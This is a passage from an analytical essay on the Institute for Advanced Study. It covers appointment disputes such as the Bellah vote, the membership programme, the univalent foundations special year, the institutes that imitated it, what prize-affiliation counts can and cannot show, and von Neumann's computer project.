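In 1935 Veblen still thought Flexner "enormously better than anyone who is likely to succeed him." Four years later the faculty was in revolt.

Stewart finally accepted Flexner's offer in 1938, and another economist, Robert Warren, followed in 1939. Flexner had not consulted the faculty about either of them. Money was already tight, and each new professor would add to the Institute's costs for years. Professors in the other Schools demanded a say in appointments and in the choice of the next director.

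Flexner resigned that year at 72. The trustees replaced him with Frank Aydelotte, a fellow trustee and the president of Swarthmore College. Time's *Aydelotte for Flexner* reported the change the same month the Institute moved into Fuld Hall, the first building of its own.

The professors had a fair complaint, since they would still have to work with Flexner's appointees after he retired. By the 1970s the whole faculty voted on nominations, although the trustees still made the final decision. This protected the professors from a director who trusted his own judgment too much, but it also meant that they voted on candidates outside their own fields, with mathematicians voting on sociologists, for example.

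### The vote on Robert Bellah

Carl Kaysen, an economist who became director in 1966, wanted to bring the social sciences back. No one voted against his first appointment in the field, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who arrived as professor of social science in 1970. Kaysen and Geertz then chose Robert Bellah, a sociologist of religion at Berkeley who had written a famous essay on "civil religion," the shared rituals and sacred texts of American public life.

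The faculty rejected Bellah early in 1973, but Kaysen went to the trustees anyway, and the Institute offered Bellah the post. Time's *Ivory Tower Tempest* described professors muttering about "contemptible conduct" and "second-rate scholarship." Kaysen canceled a Harvard lecture series four days before it began, citing "important business." *Kaysen Named Lecturer Again After 1973 Godkin Cancellation* (Howard, 1975) reports that Kaysen would not connect the cancellation with the dispute.

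Six of the Institute's historians wrote to the Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper, to dispute a Harvard social scientist's apparent suggestion that the affair was a mathematicians' plot. In *The Mail*, Setton, Thompson and colleagues gave the vote as 13 against Bellah and 8 for him, with 3 abstentions. Five of the 13 were historians, and if they had abstained, the vote would have been tied 8 to 8.

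At the same meeting, the faculty voted 15 to 2, with 6 abstentions, to support a strong program in social science. Only 11 people had backed Bellah or abstained on him, so at least four of the 15 had voted against him. Schumer's *Kaysen Cancels Kennedy School Godkin Series* reports a 14-to-6 vote on a one-year post. The figures from Setton and colleagues are more plausible, although they took one side in the quarrel, because they were at the meeting and a one-year visit would probably not have caused such a fight.

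Bellah's supporters had another explanation. According to his New York Times obituary, quoted on the blog Princeton Comment, colleagues said that the scientists did not consider religion a rigorous enough subject. Some of the scientists may well have thought so, but prejudice against social science can't be the whole explanation, given the historians' votes and Geertz's easy appointment. None of this shows whether Bellah's work was good enough.

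The Institute had no good way to settle it either. Geertz was the only one of its 27 professors with a chair in social science, and he supported Bellah. The others could either defer to him, which would in effect let one professor choose his own colleague for life, or judge sociology by the standards of history or mathematics. Veblen had chosen his colleagues too, but almost any leading mathematician would have given a skeptic much the same opinion of Alexander or von Neumann.

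Lifetime appointments without later checks require judges who know the field and mostly agree on which work is good. Such judges can still all be wrong, as the School of Mathematics may have been about Infeld. But without some agreement, a vote only shows which camp is larger, and the losing camp will still be there for the next vote.

In 1973, seventeen of the 27 professors, eight of them historians, publicly declared no confidence in Kaysen. He answered to the trustees, who kept him but could not dismiss the professors for disagreeing with him. The trustees produced a report on the affair under their chairman, J. Richardson Dilworth, and sent the faculty a memo about it on 27 April (Institute for Advanced Study archives, 1973).

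Bellah, whose eldest daughter had died that spring, turned down the post and stayed at Berkeley. Kaysen remained director until 1976. In his final report, *Report of the Director 1966-1976* (1976), he wrote that he was as confident of the Institute's excellence as he had been at the start.

The School of Social Science opened in 1973 with Geertz as its only professor. The economist Albert Hirschman joined him in 1974 and the political philosopher Michael Walzer in 1980. These three appointments took ten years, whereas the School of Mathematics had approved its first five in eleven months.

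## What the temporary members do

The Institute's professors choose about 200 members every year, though they can take years to agree on one new professor. More than 1,500 people apply for membership, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Applying to IAS*, so roughly one in eight gets a place. The professors of each School pick their own members. They look above all for people likely to do significant and original work during their stay, and they consider promising young scholars as well as famous ones.

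### From application to return

A historian who wanted to arrive in September 2027 had to apply by 15 October 2026. The Institute for Advanced Study's call for applications, *IAS School of Historical Studies*, required a research proposal of up to 1,500 words and three samples of peer-reviewed writing. Only people who had finished their doctorates in 2020 or later needed letters of recommendation. The School of Social Science refuses letters for reasons of fairness, according to a copy of its 2026–27 call on the grant-listing website fundsforNGOs. Its professors read the proposal and a writing sample and consider whether the applicant seems able to finish the project.

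Members therefore have to say in advance what they plan to work on. The Institute asks very little of them once they arrive. On a poster for 2023–24, it told historians that their only obligations were to live in Princeton during term and pursue their research, and that seminars were optional.

The terms differ between Schools:

| School | Usual stay | Duties besides research |
|---|---|---|
| Historical Studies | One or two terms | Live in or near Princeton during term |
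| Mathematics | One term to two years | None for most members |
| Natural Sciences | Three to five years for postdocs | Five-year members should be interested in mentoring |
| Social Science | One academic year | Attend a weekly seminar and present work there |

(Postdocs are researchers who have recently finished a doctorate.)

Social scientists must also rent campus housing, according to Harvard FAS's *Institute for Advanced Study*, a funding guide for Harvard's scholars. A few mathematicians have to teach. Holders of the three-year Veblen Research Instructorship spend two years teaching and doing research at Princeton University and one year at the Institute, according to the Institute's *Applying for Membership in the School of Mathematics*.

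Historians and social scientists can get a stipend of up to $80,000 for a full year, which is meant to replace the salary they lose while they are away. The Institute for Advanced Study (2021) told historians that it would cut the stipend if sabbatical pay and other grants took their total income above their usual salary, and that it would not pay for anyone to teach their classes at home. A member's university bears part of the cost, because it keeps the job open and has to find another teacher.

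Most members live on campus. In 1955 Oppenheimer hired the architect Marcel Breuer to design their housing, which he hoped would foster a community. Members eat in the same dining hall, send their children to the same nursery school and can have tea together every afternoon in Fuld Hall. David Nirenberg, the current director, calls the result "a kind of condenser for collaboration" (Hersh 2026, *Three 2026 Fields Medalists Highlight IAS’ Unique Research Environment*).

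A director can be expected to say so, and the Institute's own examples are more modest. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *The Institute Letter* (2026), the musicologist Ellie Hisama recalls a conversation with the sociologist L'Heureux Lewis-McCoy on the way to lunch or tea. He had just given a seminar in which he described minority voices as "muted" in majority settings. Hisama explained that a muted instrument can sound very different depending on the instrument and the mute, and the conversation affected how he explained the term in his published paper. This was a small improvement, and the Institute presumably chose one of its better examples.

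Most established scholars return to their universities at the end of their stay. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Additional Information*, nobody can be a member of the School of Historical Studies more than twice, and anyone who has stayed for a full year must wait five years before applying again.

Postdocs hold about 45 of the 85 memberships that the School of Mathematics awards each year, including the joint posts with nearby universities. They usually have no job to return to. The Institute doesn't require papers from them, but their next employer will want to see some. Postdocs with two years in Princeton are therefore probably less free to work on a problem they may not solve than the terms of the membership suggest.

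### What the professors get out of it

If about 60 mathematicians are in residence at a time and stay for a year and a half on average, a professor who serves thirty years will overlap with about 1,200 of them. They bring problems that people in other departments are stuck on, and news of unpublished results. Many work on subjects that interest one of the professors. Others work in fields where the Institute has no professor, which gives the School some contact with those fields.

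Members also give professors younger collaborators. In its call for 2027–28, the Institute for Advanced Study's *MEMBER, VISITING PROFESSOR or SABBATICAL VISITOR* (2026), the School of Natural Sciences says that it selects postdocs for their ability to work independently, but that they often collaborate with each other and with professors at the Institute or Princeton University. Members also do some of the mentoring. The School of Mathematics asks its von Neumann Fellows, who are mid-career mathematicians, to look after four to six postdocs each and take them to lunch two to four times a term at the School's expense.

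The programme also lets the professors assess people they might later want to appoint permanently. Gödel first came as a member in 1933 and became a professor in 1953. By then his colleagues had known him for twenty years, far longer than a university would take to decide on tenure.

In the 1930s the Institute's professors found much of their company at Princeton University. Until Fuld Hall opened in 1939, the Institute's mathematicians worked in Fine Hall among the university's professors and students. Veblen had supervised much of Fine Hall's design while he was still at the university, and made sure it included places to meet. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly, the common room had leather chairs, chess tables and a blackboard nearby in case of arguments. Veblen had also started the daily teas.

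This makes it hard to say how much of Princeton's mathematics in those years was due to the Institute. Its visitors had a strong university department down the corridor, with students in it, and would have learned a lot there even without the Institute's professors. The two groups remained close after the move. Misha Tsodyks, a professor at the Institute, and Sebastian Seung of Princeton University organized the Institute's 2026–27 special program on modeling the vision of flies. Flexner was right to resist Newark, and a copy of the Institute built far from any good university would lack the university colleagues that the original had from its first day.

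### The special year on univalent foundations

Each year the professors of mathematics choose a subject they think is important and ready for progress, and about 20 of the School's memberships go to people who want to work on it. In 2012–13 they chose univalent foundations, a new way of setting out the basic rules of mathematics.

Mathematicians usually assume that someone patient enough could rewrite their proofs as long chains of tiny logical steps from the axioms of set theory, but hardly anybody does it. Steve Awodey and Thierry Coquand, two organizers of the year, point out in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations and the Large-Scale Formalization of Mathematics* that Bertrand Russell's system needed 362 pages to reach 1 + 1 = 2. A computer program called a proof assistant can do the tedious work of checking every step. Many proof assistants use type theory instead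 of set theory. In type theory every object belongs to a type, much as each piece of data in a computer program has a type such as number or text.

Vladimir Voevodsky, a professor at the Institute, noticed that types behave like the spaces studied in homotopy theory, the mathematics of continuous deformation. Awodey and his student Michael Warren found the same connection independently. On this view, an object is a point in a space, and a proof that two objects are equal is a path from one point to the other. Voevodsky then proposed a new rule, the univalence axiom:

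**(A = B) ≃ (A ≃ B)**

The left side stands for the ways in which A and B can be equal, and the right side for the ways of matching A with B so that nothing is lost. The sign in the middle means that the two sides themselves match. Suppose A contains heads and tails, and B contains yes and no. There are two ways to match them, since heads can go with yes or with no. Under the axiom, each matching gives a proof that A equals B, and anything true of A is also true of B. Mathematicians have always treated such objects as the same when convenient, although they are different in ordinary set theory, and the axiom justifies this practice.

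Voevodsky, a permanent professor at the Institute, had won a Fields Medal for work in another part of mathematics and had been interested in proof assistants since 2004. In 2009, Andrew Appel taught a course on programming languages at nearby Princeton University, using a proof assistant called Coq. *Homotopy Type Theory* (2013), the Institute's short report on the year, describes the course as especially important to Voevodsky's ideas.

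He could not have built the new system alone, because it required expertise in logic and computer science as well as in his own field. The special year brought him people with that expertise. He organized it with Awodey, from Carnegie Mellon University, and Coquand, from the University of Gothenburg. Per Martin-Löf, who had devised the version of type theory that the others were extending, also came. The preface to the Univalent Foundations Program's *Homotopy Type Theory* (2013), the book that came out of the year, lists 27 official participants, along with six students and 24 shorter- and longer-term visitors.

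In the first term, Voevodsky lectured every week and the members formed working groups. Andrej Bauer of the University of Ljubljana led one that adapted Coq to the new system and had a working version by the end of the term. Another group used proof assistants to develop homotopy theory. Peter Aczel of the University of Manchester started a third to work out how to write type theory in ordinary mathematical English, so that people could read it without learning a formal language.

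Aczel's group produced the book, though its members write in the preface that "We did not set out to write a book." One of them, Shulman, recalls in *The HoTT Book* (2013) that they met a few times and argued, then realized they needed something to focus the discussion. They started writing up recent results in the new style. To keep the style consistent, they treated each piece as a chapter of an imaginary book, and eventually noticed they were writing a real one.

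They organized the work quite tightly. According to their planning page, which survives on the mathematics wiki nLab, they assigned most chapters to particular people and scheduled a meeting every Tuesday at 1:30. Mike Shulman was "technical dictator" and Aczel was "logical dictator." When people disagreed about notation, they typed a placeholder command and carried on, since they could change every instance later by redefining the command. The group hoped to have a first draft by 7 December 2012. The finished book, about 600 pages long, came out on 20 June 2013.

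Bauer wrote for the Institute for Advanced Study that two dozen mathematicians had written the book in less than half a year. The planning must have started before that December deadline, so "half a year" can cover only the main period of writing. Far fewer than two dozen people wrote a lot of the text; one of them (apparently Shulman) later said on the Category Theory Zulip, an online forum, that they would roughly fit around a large table. The writing was still very fast for a long book about a subject only a few years old.

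Bauer, one of the participants, credited the speed partly to GitHub, a website where programmers share and edit code, because two dozen people could not have managed by emailing files. He put more weight on the mood of the group. People shared half-finished ideas and lost track of who had contributed what, and the book names the whole program as its author instead of individuals. He admitted that academic careers depend on credit, which makes this arrangement harder for a postdoc to accept than for a tenured professor.

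Awodey thought it mattered most that they were "basically living together on a space ship for nearly a year," with daily seminars, meals and walks. Sometimes they sat around a table and wrote together on their laptops. He doubted it would have gone the same way online. The other writer in that discussion agreed that living together had helped a lot, but thought a group could manage online if one or two people had a clear vision and the power to edit everything.

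Proof assistants probably helped as well. The group had formalized the hardest parts of the book before writing them up, so a computer had already checked many of the arguments. Most theorists have to wait for a colleague to find their mistakes, but the group could learn within minutes that a proof had failed, which makes it safer to try risky ideas.

The year looked little like Flexner's picture of scholars left to their own devices. It had a theme chosen by the School, a weekly schedule and a joint book with a target date. Nobody had promised the book to the Institute or a funder, and the members could have dropped it at any time. But they gave themselves chapter assignments and a deadline because unstructured discussion was getting them nowhere. After Aczel's death in 2023, Bauer wrote in a tribute on nLab's *Peter Aczel* that without Aczel's initiative there would have been no book.

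The School holds a special year every year, and the one on univalent foundations is well known because it went so well. Most have less visible results. In a ten-year look back at the 2014–15 special year, published by the Institute for Advanced Study, a participant describes how several topics in geometry have flourished since, often through people who had attended. The year in Princeton may have helped them, but the School had invited them because they were already good, so many would have proved fine theorems anyway. The univalent foundations book is better evidence that a special year can make a difference because, if Awodey is right, that particular group had to be in one place to write it.

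The book's writers hoped that univalent foundations would become a practical alternative to set theory. Homotopy type theory is now an established research field, but despite the book's success, most mathematicians still take set theory for granted, and the type theory of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, is incompatible with the univalence axiom.

### What the imitators kept

Ten institutes belong to a consortium with the self-mocking name Some Institutes for Advanced Study. Its members say they follow the Princeton model, but the other nine left out the lifetime professors:

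| Institutes | Permanent scholars | Temporary scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | About 25 professors | One term to a few years |
| Stanford, North Carolina, the Netherlands, Jerusalem, Nantes and Stellenbosch | No lifetime faculty | Usually up to a year |
| Radcliffe, which is part of Harvard | No separate lifetime faculty | Usually a year |
| Berlin and Uppsala | A few scholars with long-term ties | Usually up to a year |

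Berlin's "permanent fellows" generally have their main jobs elsewhere, so even they are not much like Princeton's professors.

The consortium's conditions for new members fit this pattern. An institute must have a competitive fellowship programme, stable funding and independence from any single university, company or government department, but it does not need permanent professors. The consortium also wants institutes to assess each applicant individually rather than simply admit people as part of a themed group. This is a sensible protection against favoritism, but an institute that applied it strictly might find it harder to gather a team like the one that wrote the univalent foundations book.

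Two institutes outside the consortium did keep permanent posts. Éamon de Valera, the Irish prime minister and a former mathematics teacher, founded the Dublin Institute for Advanced Studies in 1940 with schools of theoretical physics and Celtic studies. He recruited the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who had left Austria after the Nazis took over. The businessman Léon Motchane founded the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHES), near Paris, in 1958. It has a handful of permanent professors in mathematics and theoretical physics and many more visitors. In its newsletter, IHES (2025) promises its scientists "total freedom" and announces its fourth fundraising campaign.

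Part of the difference is financial. The Institute's Schools spend $0.8 million a year per professor on salaries and benefits, which would pay ten scholars the maximum stipend of $80,000, before housing and other costs. A fellowship programme can also shrink in a bad year.

But cost can't be the only reason, and at least some founders must have preferred visitors. The center at Stanford began in 1954 with money from the Ford Foundation, then the richest foundation in the United States, and Radcliffe has Harvard's backing. Either could probably have afforded a few lifetime posts. Ireland paid for some in 1940, when it was a poor country.

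They may have had the Bellah affair, or something like it, in mind. An institute that appoints only temporary fellows never has to quarrel over a post that someone will hold for thirty years. Most of the institutes without permanent professors concentrate on the humanities and social sciences, while IHES and half of the original Dublin institute were devoted to mathematics and physics, where appointments are less contentious. The Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge and the Simons Laufer Mathematical Sciences Institute in Berkeley are exceptions, since they bring mathematicians together for themed programmes but have no permanent professors either.

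The pattern of copying is decent evidence of what founders wanted and could pay for, but not of what produces good research. Founders had to choose before they could see any results, and hardly anyone has compared the two designs since. Such a comparison would be difficult because a fellow may start a book in Stanford and finish it five years later in Chicago, and because an institute that closed would not appear on the consortium's list.

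Most fellowship institutes also rely on permanent posts that other employers pay for. The Institute's imitators removed lifetime salaries from their own budgets, but many of their fellows still had secure jobs elsewhere. A historian can take a risk during a year in Berlin partly because a university at home is holding a job open.

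## What the Institute can take credit for

Hersh reported in August 2026 that 49 of the 68 winners of the Fields Medal, awarded every four years to mathematicians under 40, have had some tie to the Institute. By October 2025 the Institute also counted 37 Nobel laureates and 24 of the 28 winners of the Abel Prize, a mathematics prize with no age limit. The Abel Prize website lists Gerd Faltings, an Institute member in 1988 and 1992–93, as the 2026 laureate, which should bring the Institute's Abel count to 25 of 29.

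### Who gets counted

All of these figures are affiliation counts, which include every prizewinner who was ever at an institution, whenever they came and however long they stayed. T. S. Eliot is one of the Institute's Nobel laureates because he spent the autumn of 1948 there, 26 years after publishing *The Waste Land*. The physicist John Hopfield joined the count when he won in 2024 (Town Topics, 2024), because he had been a visiting professor from 2010 to 2013. He had published his prizewinning work on neural networks in 1982.

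The Institute's booklet for 2010–11 gives "some twenty-two" Nobel laureates, but a later list (Institute for Advanced Study, 2012) has 33. Only one of the 33 won the prize between the two counts, so the Institute must have changed its rules for counting or found people it had missed.

The Institute for Advanced Study's *Mission Statement* credits the Institute with 44 of 62 Fields medallists, while its history page gives 46 of 64, although nobody won a medal between 2022 and 2026. The total was never 62, since it rose from 60 in 2018 to 64 in 2022. The Institute's 2014 list also includes Andrew Wiles, who was just over 40 when he finished proving Fermat's Last Theorem, and so received a silver plate instead of a medal. The booklet's figure of 38 out of 52 seems to include him in the 38 but not in the 52.

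These slips make little difference. A more serious problem is that several institutions can count the same person. Princeton University claims Yu Deng, John Pardon and Jacob Tsimerman in *Princeton alumni awarded three of four 2026 Fields Medals in math* (2026). MIT claims Deng and Hong Wang in *Yu Deng ’11 and Hong Wang PhD ’19 awarded Fields Medal* (Kwok, 2026). The Institute claims Pardon, Tsimerman and Wang. Each of the four medallists therefore counts for two of the three institutions.

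Many medallists could also have visited the Institute even if a stay there did nothing for anyone's work. Suppose each medallist has a one in 15 chance of visiting in any given year. Over 20 years, 1 − (14/15)²⁰ of them, or about 75 percent, would visit at least once. The actual share is 72 percent. A one in 15 chance is plausible for a School that awards about 85 memberships a year and tries to give them to the best mathematicians in the world.

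### When the medallists came

Nirenberg, the director, told Hersh that the record is not simply the result of recruiting accomplished mathematicians. He described the Institute's appointments as ways in which it "tries to see into the future." But six of the 40 people on the 2014 list first came after they had received the medal, when their ability was already widely recognized. A seventh, Alan Baker, came in the autumn of the year he won.

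The ten medallists below won between 1936 and 2026. They are not a random sample, since their best-known results are unusually easy to date.

| Medallist | Main prized work | At the Institute | The stay came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lars Ahlfors (1936) | Covering surfaces, 1935 | 1962, 1966–67 | After |
| Atle Selberg (1950) | Elementary proof of the prime number theorem, 1948 | 1947–48, and permanently from 1949 | During |
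| Jean-Pierre Serre (1954) | Homotopy groups of spheres, 1951 | Many stays from 1955 | After |
| John Milnor (1962) | Exotic spheres, 1956 | 1966, and as professor 1970–90 | After |
| Paul Cohen (1966) | The continuum hypothesis, 1963 | 1959–61, 1967 | Before |
| Gerd Faltings (1986) | The Mordell conjecture, 1983 | 1988, 1992–93 | After |
| Ngô Bảo Châu (2010) | The fundamental lemma, 2008 | 2006, 2007–10 | During |
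| Martin Hairer (2014) | Regularity structures, 2013 | Spring 2014 | After |
| June Huh (2022) | Hodge theory in combinatorics, 2015 | 2014–20 | During |
| Hong Wang (2026) | The Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions, 2025 | 2019–21 | Before |

The Institute can't have helped with the prized work of the five who arrived after doing it. It may have helped Cohen and Wang, but so may many others. Cohen worked mainly in analysis while he was a member and turned to set theory later, at Stanford. Wang had learned the kind of mathematics behind the Kakeya result as a doctoral student at MIT. She proved the result with Joshua Zahl four years after leaving Princeton.

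Selberg's work on the prime number theorem is a better case for the Institute. The theorem gives the approximate number of primes below a large number *x*, which is *x* divided by its natural logarithm. Mathematicians had long thought that any proof would need complex analysis, but in 1948 Selberg found a formula that avoided it. That summer Pál Turán, another visitor, explained the formula to Paul Erdős, who was also in Princeton. Erdős used it to prove something new about the gaps between primes, and within days Selberg had combined the two results into a proof of the theorem. He and Erdős then fell out over the credit. The proof might have come anyway, but it came that summer because all three were in Princeton and had time to talk.

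Members and visitors account for most of the tally, so it provides very little evidence about permanent posts. Ten of the 40 people on the 2014 list were professors at some point, and six of those already had the medal when appointed. Edward Witten is the only one who did a large part of the work that won the medal as a professor.

The list of Nobel laureates is similar. Seven of the 33 first came to the Institute after winning. Five were professors there at some point, but only Chen Ning Yang held that post when he and Tsung-Dao Lee did their prize-winning work on parity. David Gross and Frank Wilczek shared the 2004 physics prize for a discovery they made at Princeton University in 1973. Both are on the list because they became members of the Institute afterward, Gross later that year and Wilczek in 1977.

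Prizes are a poor measure of the value of permanent posts. A mathematician who joins the Institute's faculty at 45 is too old for a Fields Medal, and nobody can win a second one. Selberg already had his when he became a professor in 1951, so the trace formula he published in 1956 adds nothing to a count of medals. Many mathematicians value it more than the work that won him the medal. The formula relates the frequencies at which certain curved surfaces vibrate to the lengths of the closed paths on them.

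### Where three famous results came from

The Institute for Advanced Study also claims credit for ideas, saying, for example, that research there provided the foundations of game theory. John von Neumann proved the field's central theorem in 1928, while working in Germany. He was an Institute professor when he wrote the book that made game theory a field, but his co-author, Oskar Morgenstern, was an economist at Princeton University. The Institute deserves some credit, but less than its wording implies, and the same is true of some of the work it is best known for.

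**Gödel and the continuum hypothesis.** There are more real numbers than whole numbers, though both sets are infinite. In 1878 Georg Cantor proposed the continuum hypothesis, that no set has a size between the two. Kurt Gödel announced in 1938 that nobody can refute it from the standard axioms of set theory, unless those axioms contradict themselves.

Gödel built a restricted universe of sets in stages, starting with the empty set and adding at each stage only the sets that a formula could define from those already there. All the standard axioms hold in this universe, and so does the continuum hypothesis. Anyone who refuted the hypothesis from the axioms would therefore have found a contradiction in the axioms themselves. In 1963 Cohen proved that the hypothesis can't be proved from these axioms either.

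Gödel found the decisive step in Vienna in June 1937. He was an unsalaried lecturer there, lived largely on family money, and was teaching a course on set theory that term. But he had already visited the Institute twice as a member, and during the second visit, in 1935, he told von Neumann about an earlier part of the argument. He returned in the autumn of 1938 and lectured on the finished proof, and a book based on the lectures appeared in 1940. That year he fled Austria and settled in Princeton.

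Freedom probably mattered to Gödel, who worked slowly and was often ill, but he had a good deal of it in Vienna. The Institute gave him money, a first-rate reader and eventually a safe place to live.

**The Langlands programme.** Robert Langlands conjectured that many problems about whole numbers are secretly problems about highly symmetric functions. Mathematicians already knew some cases of this. Take the equation *y*² + *y* = *x*³ − *x*², choose a prime *p*, and count the solutions when only remainders after division by *p* matter. Then multiply out the infinite product

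***q*(1 − *q*)²(1 − *q*¹¹)²(1 − *q*²)²(1 − *q*²²)²(1 − *q*³)²(1 − *q*³³)²…**

For every prime *p*, the number of solutions is *p* minus the coefficient of *q*ᵖ. For *p* = 2, the coefficient is −2 and there are four solutions. Langlands proposed that a vast range of equations have matching functions of this general kind.

He worked this out at Princeton University, where he was an associate professor with classes to teach. He had spent 1962–63 at the Institute as a member, but he did not join its faculty until 1972. The main idea came to him over the Christmas vacation of 1966. In January 1967 he set it out in a 17-page handwritten letter to André Weil, one of the Institute's professors, and invited Weil to throw it away if it did not interest him. Weil had it typed, and copies began to circulate.

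So the university was paying Langlands when he had the original idea, although he had it during a vacation, which slightly supports the case for time without classes. The reader was at the Institute, which later gave Langlands 35 years to develop the programme before he retired. Ngô was a member of the Institute when he proved the fundamental lemma, an identity that Langlands and others needed for much of their later work. He had begun on it in France, where he and Gérard Laumon proved an important case. When Nirenberg talked to Hersh about the programme, he credited the Institute with hiring Langlands and helping to advance the subject, which is fair because he didn't claim that the programme began there.

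**Witten and M-theory.** String theorists suppose that particles are tiny vibrating strings. By the 1980s they had five versions of the theory, which was a problem for a theory meant to explain everything. At a conference in Los Angeles in March 1995, Witten argued that all five are approximations to a single eleven-dimensional theory, which he later named M-theory.

Part of Witten's evidence came from a ten-dimensional version of string theory. It contains heavy particles whose masses are whole-number multiples of 1/(*g*ℓ), where *g* is the strength with which strings interact and ℓ is their length. Particles moving around a hidden circle of radius *R* would show the same pattern, in multiples of 1/*R*. Witten concluded that the theory has an eleventh dimension, curled into a circle of radius *g*ℓ. Physicists had missed it because they usually calculated with *g* close to zero, where the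 circle shrinks to nothing.

M-theory is the best candidate for a product of the Institute's permanent posts. Witten had been a professor there since 1987, with no obligation to produce it or anything else. But Chris Hull and Paul Townsend, who held ordinary university posts in Britain, had published closely related ideas in the months before he proposed it. Witten had also done some of his most admired work while teaching at Princeton University, so although freedom from duties may have helped him, he evidently did not need it to do great work.

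### Von Neumann's computer

None of these people needed much more than a desk, but von Neumann's largest project needed a building, a staff of engineers and money from the armed forces. During the Second World War he had helped plan EDVAC, an Army computer at the University of Pennsylvania. Its predecessor, ENIAC, could calculate quickly, but its operators had to reset switches and cables for every new problem. In June 1945 von Neumann described a machine that would keep its instructions in the same memory as its data, so that the program would be as easy to change as the numbers. He now wanted to build such a machine for science, especially for problems such as weather forecasting, where the equations were known but took too much work to solve by hand.

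The Institute was an odd place to build a computer. Von Neumann had to get permission to build anything there because the Institute was committed to theory, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding Aid for Director's Office*, a guide to the project's files. The Institute contributed some money, staff and space, but most of the funding came from the Army, the Office of Naval Research and the Atomic Energy Commission. The electronics company RCA was closely involved at the start and IBM took some part, but neither gave money. The files include more than a dozen folders of contracts, so the Institute's rule against contract research plainly had exceptions.

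Von Neumann had mostly worked with pencil and paper, and Invention & Technology's *How Von Neumann Showed The Way* notes that he had never managed the design and construction of equipment. He relied on Herman Goldstine, a mathematician who had overseen ENIAC for the Army, and on Julian Bigelow, the chief engineer. Willis Ware, one of Bigelow's engineers, said in *An Interview with WILLIS H. WARE* (Stern, 1981) that the team assembled in the summer of 1946. It also included Ralph Slutz and James Pomerene, and Pomerene took over from Bigelow partway through the project, according to the Computer History Wiki's *IAS computer*.

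Memory was the hardest part. The team had planned to use the Selectron, a storage tube that RCA was developing nearby. But the company gave priority to color television, according to The RCA Selectron's *The people of the Institute for Advanced Study*, and the engineers gave up waiting. Pomerene led the design of a replacement that used cathode-ray tubes, a method from Manchester, England. Each of 40 tubes held 1,024 spots of electric charge, and the machine read one spot from every tube at once to get a 40-digit binary number. The whole memory held about five kilobytes.

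The team owed its sponsors reports on all this work. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Electronic Computer Project* lists some 25 reports issued between 1946 and 1957. The first, by Arthur Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, set out the logical design in June 1946, before most of the hardware existed. Five progress reports on the hardware followed, one every six months from January 1947 to January 1949, but the sixth did not appear until September 1951. Goldstine and von Neumann also wrote three volumes on how to program the machine before it was ready to use. The later reports include final accounts of particular contracts, with the contract numbers in their titles.

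Von Neumann wanted the work to be public, and he had broken with ENIAC's chief designers, John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert, who were starting a computer business. Because the reports circulated freely, other groups could begin building from the design long before the original was finished. Ware guessed that they started in 1947 or 1948. Los Alamos, the RAND Corporation and the University of Illinois all built related machines, as did groups in Sweden, Israel and Australia. The Computer History Museum credits the project with inspiring laboratories and companies around the world.

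The computer began calculating in the summer of 1951, and the Institute dedicated it the following year. Its first large job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, which ran day and night for about two months. The project's meteorologists, under Jule Charney, had made the first computer weather forecasts on ENIAC in 1950 because their own machine wasn't ready. Once it was, they used it to run better models. In 1955 Norman Phillips simulated about a month of the atmosphere's circulation, starting from air at rest, and climate scientists regard this as the first climate model. Hedvig Selberg, Atle's wife, programmed a test of a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers. The results cast doubt on it, and other mathematicians later proved it false.

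Some of the professors opposed the project from the beginning. *IAS Machine (Institute for Advanced Study Computer)*, an online history, includes Einstein among them and quotes him as fearing that it would "further ideas of 'preventive' wars." This is weak evidence of what Einstein thought, though the view would have been in character, and the first big calculation suggests that his fear had some basis. Others disliked having engineers and a workshop at an institute for theory.

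The project ended soon after von Neumann lost interest in it. He left for the Atomic Energy Commission in 1955 and died in 1957. Charney and Phillips moved to MIT in 1956. The last contract reports are from the summer of 1957, and Princeton University became the main user of the machine until it stopped running around 1960. It is now in the Smithsonian. The Institute did not replace the machine or the people who had built it. Freeman Dyson, a professor there, later blamed the closing of the computer group on his colleagues' snobbery and thought it had been a disaster for science.

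The Institute for Advanced Study now lists the computer first among the achievements its research laid the foundations for. It has a right to be proud, but the stored-program idea came out of a wartime Army project in Philadelphia, and engineers in Manchester had a small stored-program machine running by June 1948. The Institute team's special contribution was a good design that anyone could copy.

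This achievement does not fit easily with the idea that scholars do best when nobody asks them for anything. The engineers had a fixed goal, paying customers and reports to write. Von Neumann's permanent post did matter, because it let him leave pure mathematics for electronics without worrying about his career. He also chose the goal himself before he looked for sponsors. But his freedom would not have produced a computer without a staff who worked to a plan.

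### Mathematics, physics and engineering

The Institute's record is strongest in mathematics. Several members did prizewinning work while they were there, and the univalent foundations book might not exist if its writers had not lived in the same place for a year. Selberg's trace formula and Langlands's later work came from permanent professors. We can't tell from this record how much of the work would have happened at a good university with a light teaching load, which is where Langlands had his most famous idea.

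The case rests on fewer people in theoretical physics. Lee and Yang's work and M-theory are substantial achievements, but many of the physicists in the Nobel count were young visitors who made their names elsewhere, or famous ones who came for a term. The Institute's only engineering project succeeded with methods the Institute normally avoids. The professors responded by ending engineering work there, so nobody knows whether a second project would have gone as well.

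To find out what the Institute adds, someone would have to compare its scholars with equally good people who never went. The 19 Fields medallists with no tie to it don't provide that comparison, because they all won the medal and so can't show how many talented people fail without a stay in Princeton. Some of them, such as Soviet mathematicians who could not travel, also had careers that differed from those of Institute members in many other ways. Scholars who turned down an invitation are a poor comparison too, because they usually had a better option.

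A researcher could run a fairer test by using the Institute's own files to follow two groups of applicants for 20 years. The Institute turns away most applicants, so every year some must only just get in and others only just miss. These two groups should be about equally promising. Some of those who missed would apply again and get in later, which would blur the difference. Even a clear result would only measure the value of a year or two as a member. No one could run the same test on permanent professorships, because the Institute appoints too few professors and knows too much about each of them beforehand.

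## Does theory suffer without students and experiments

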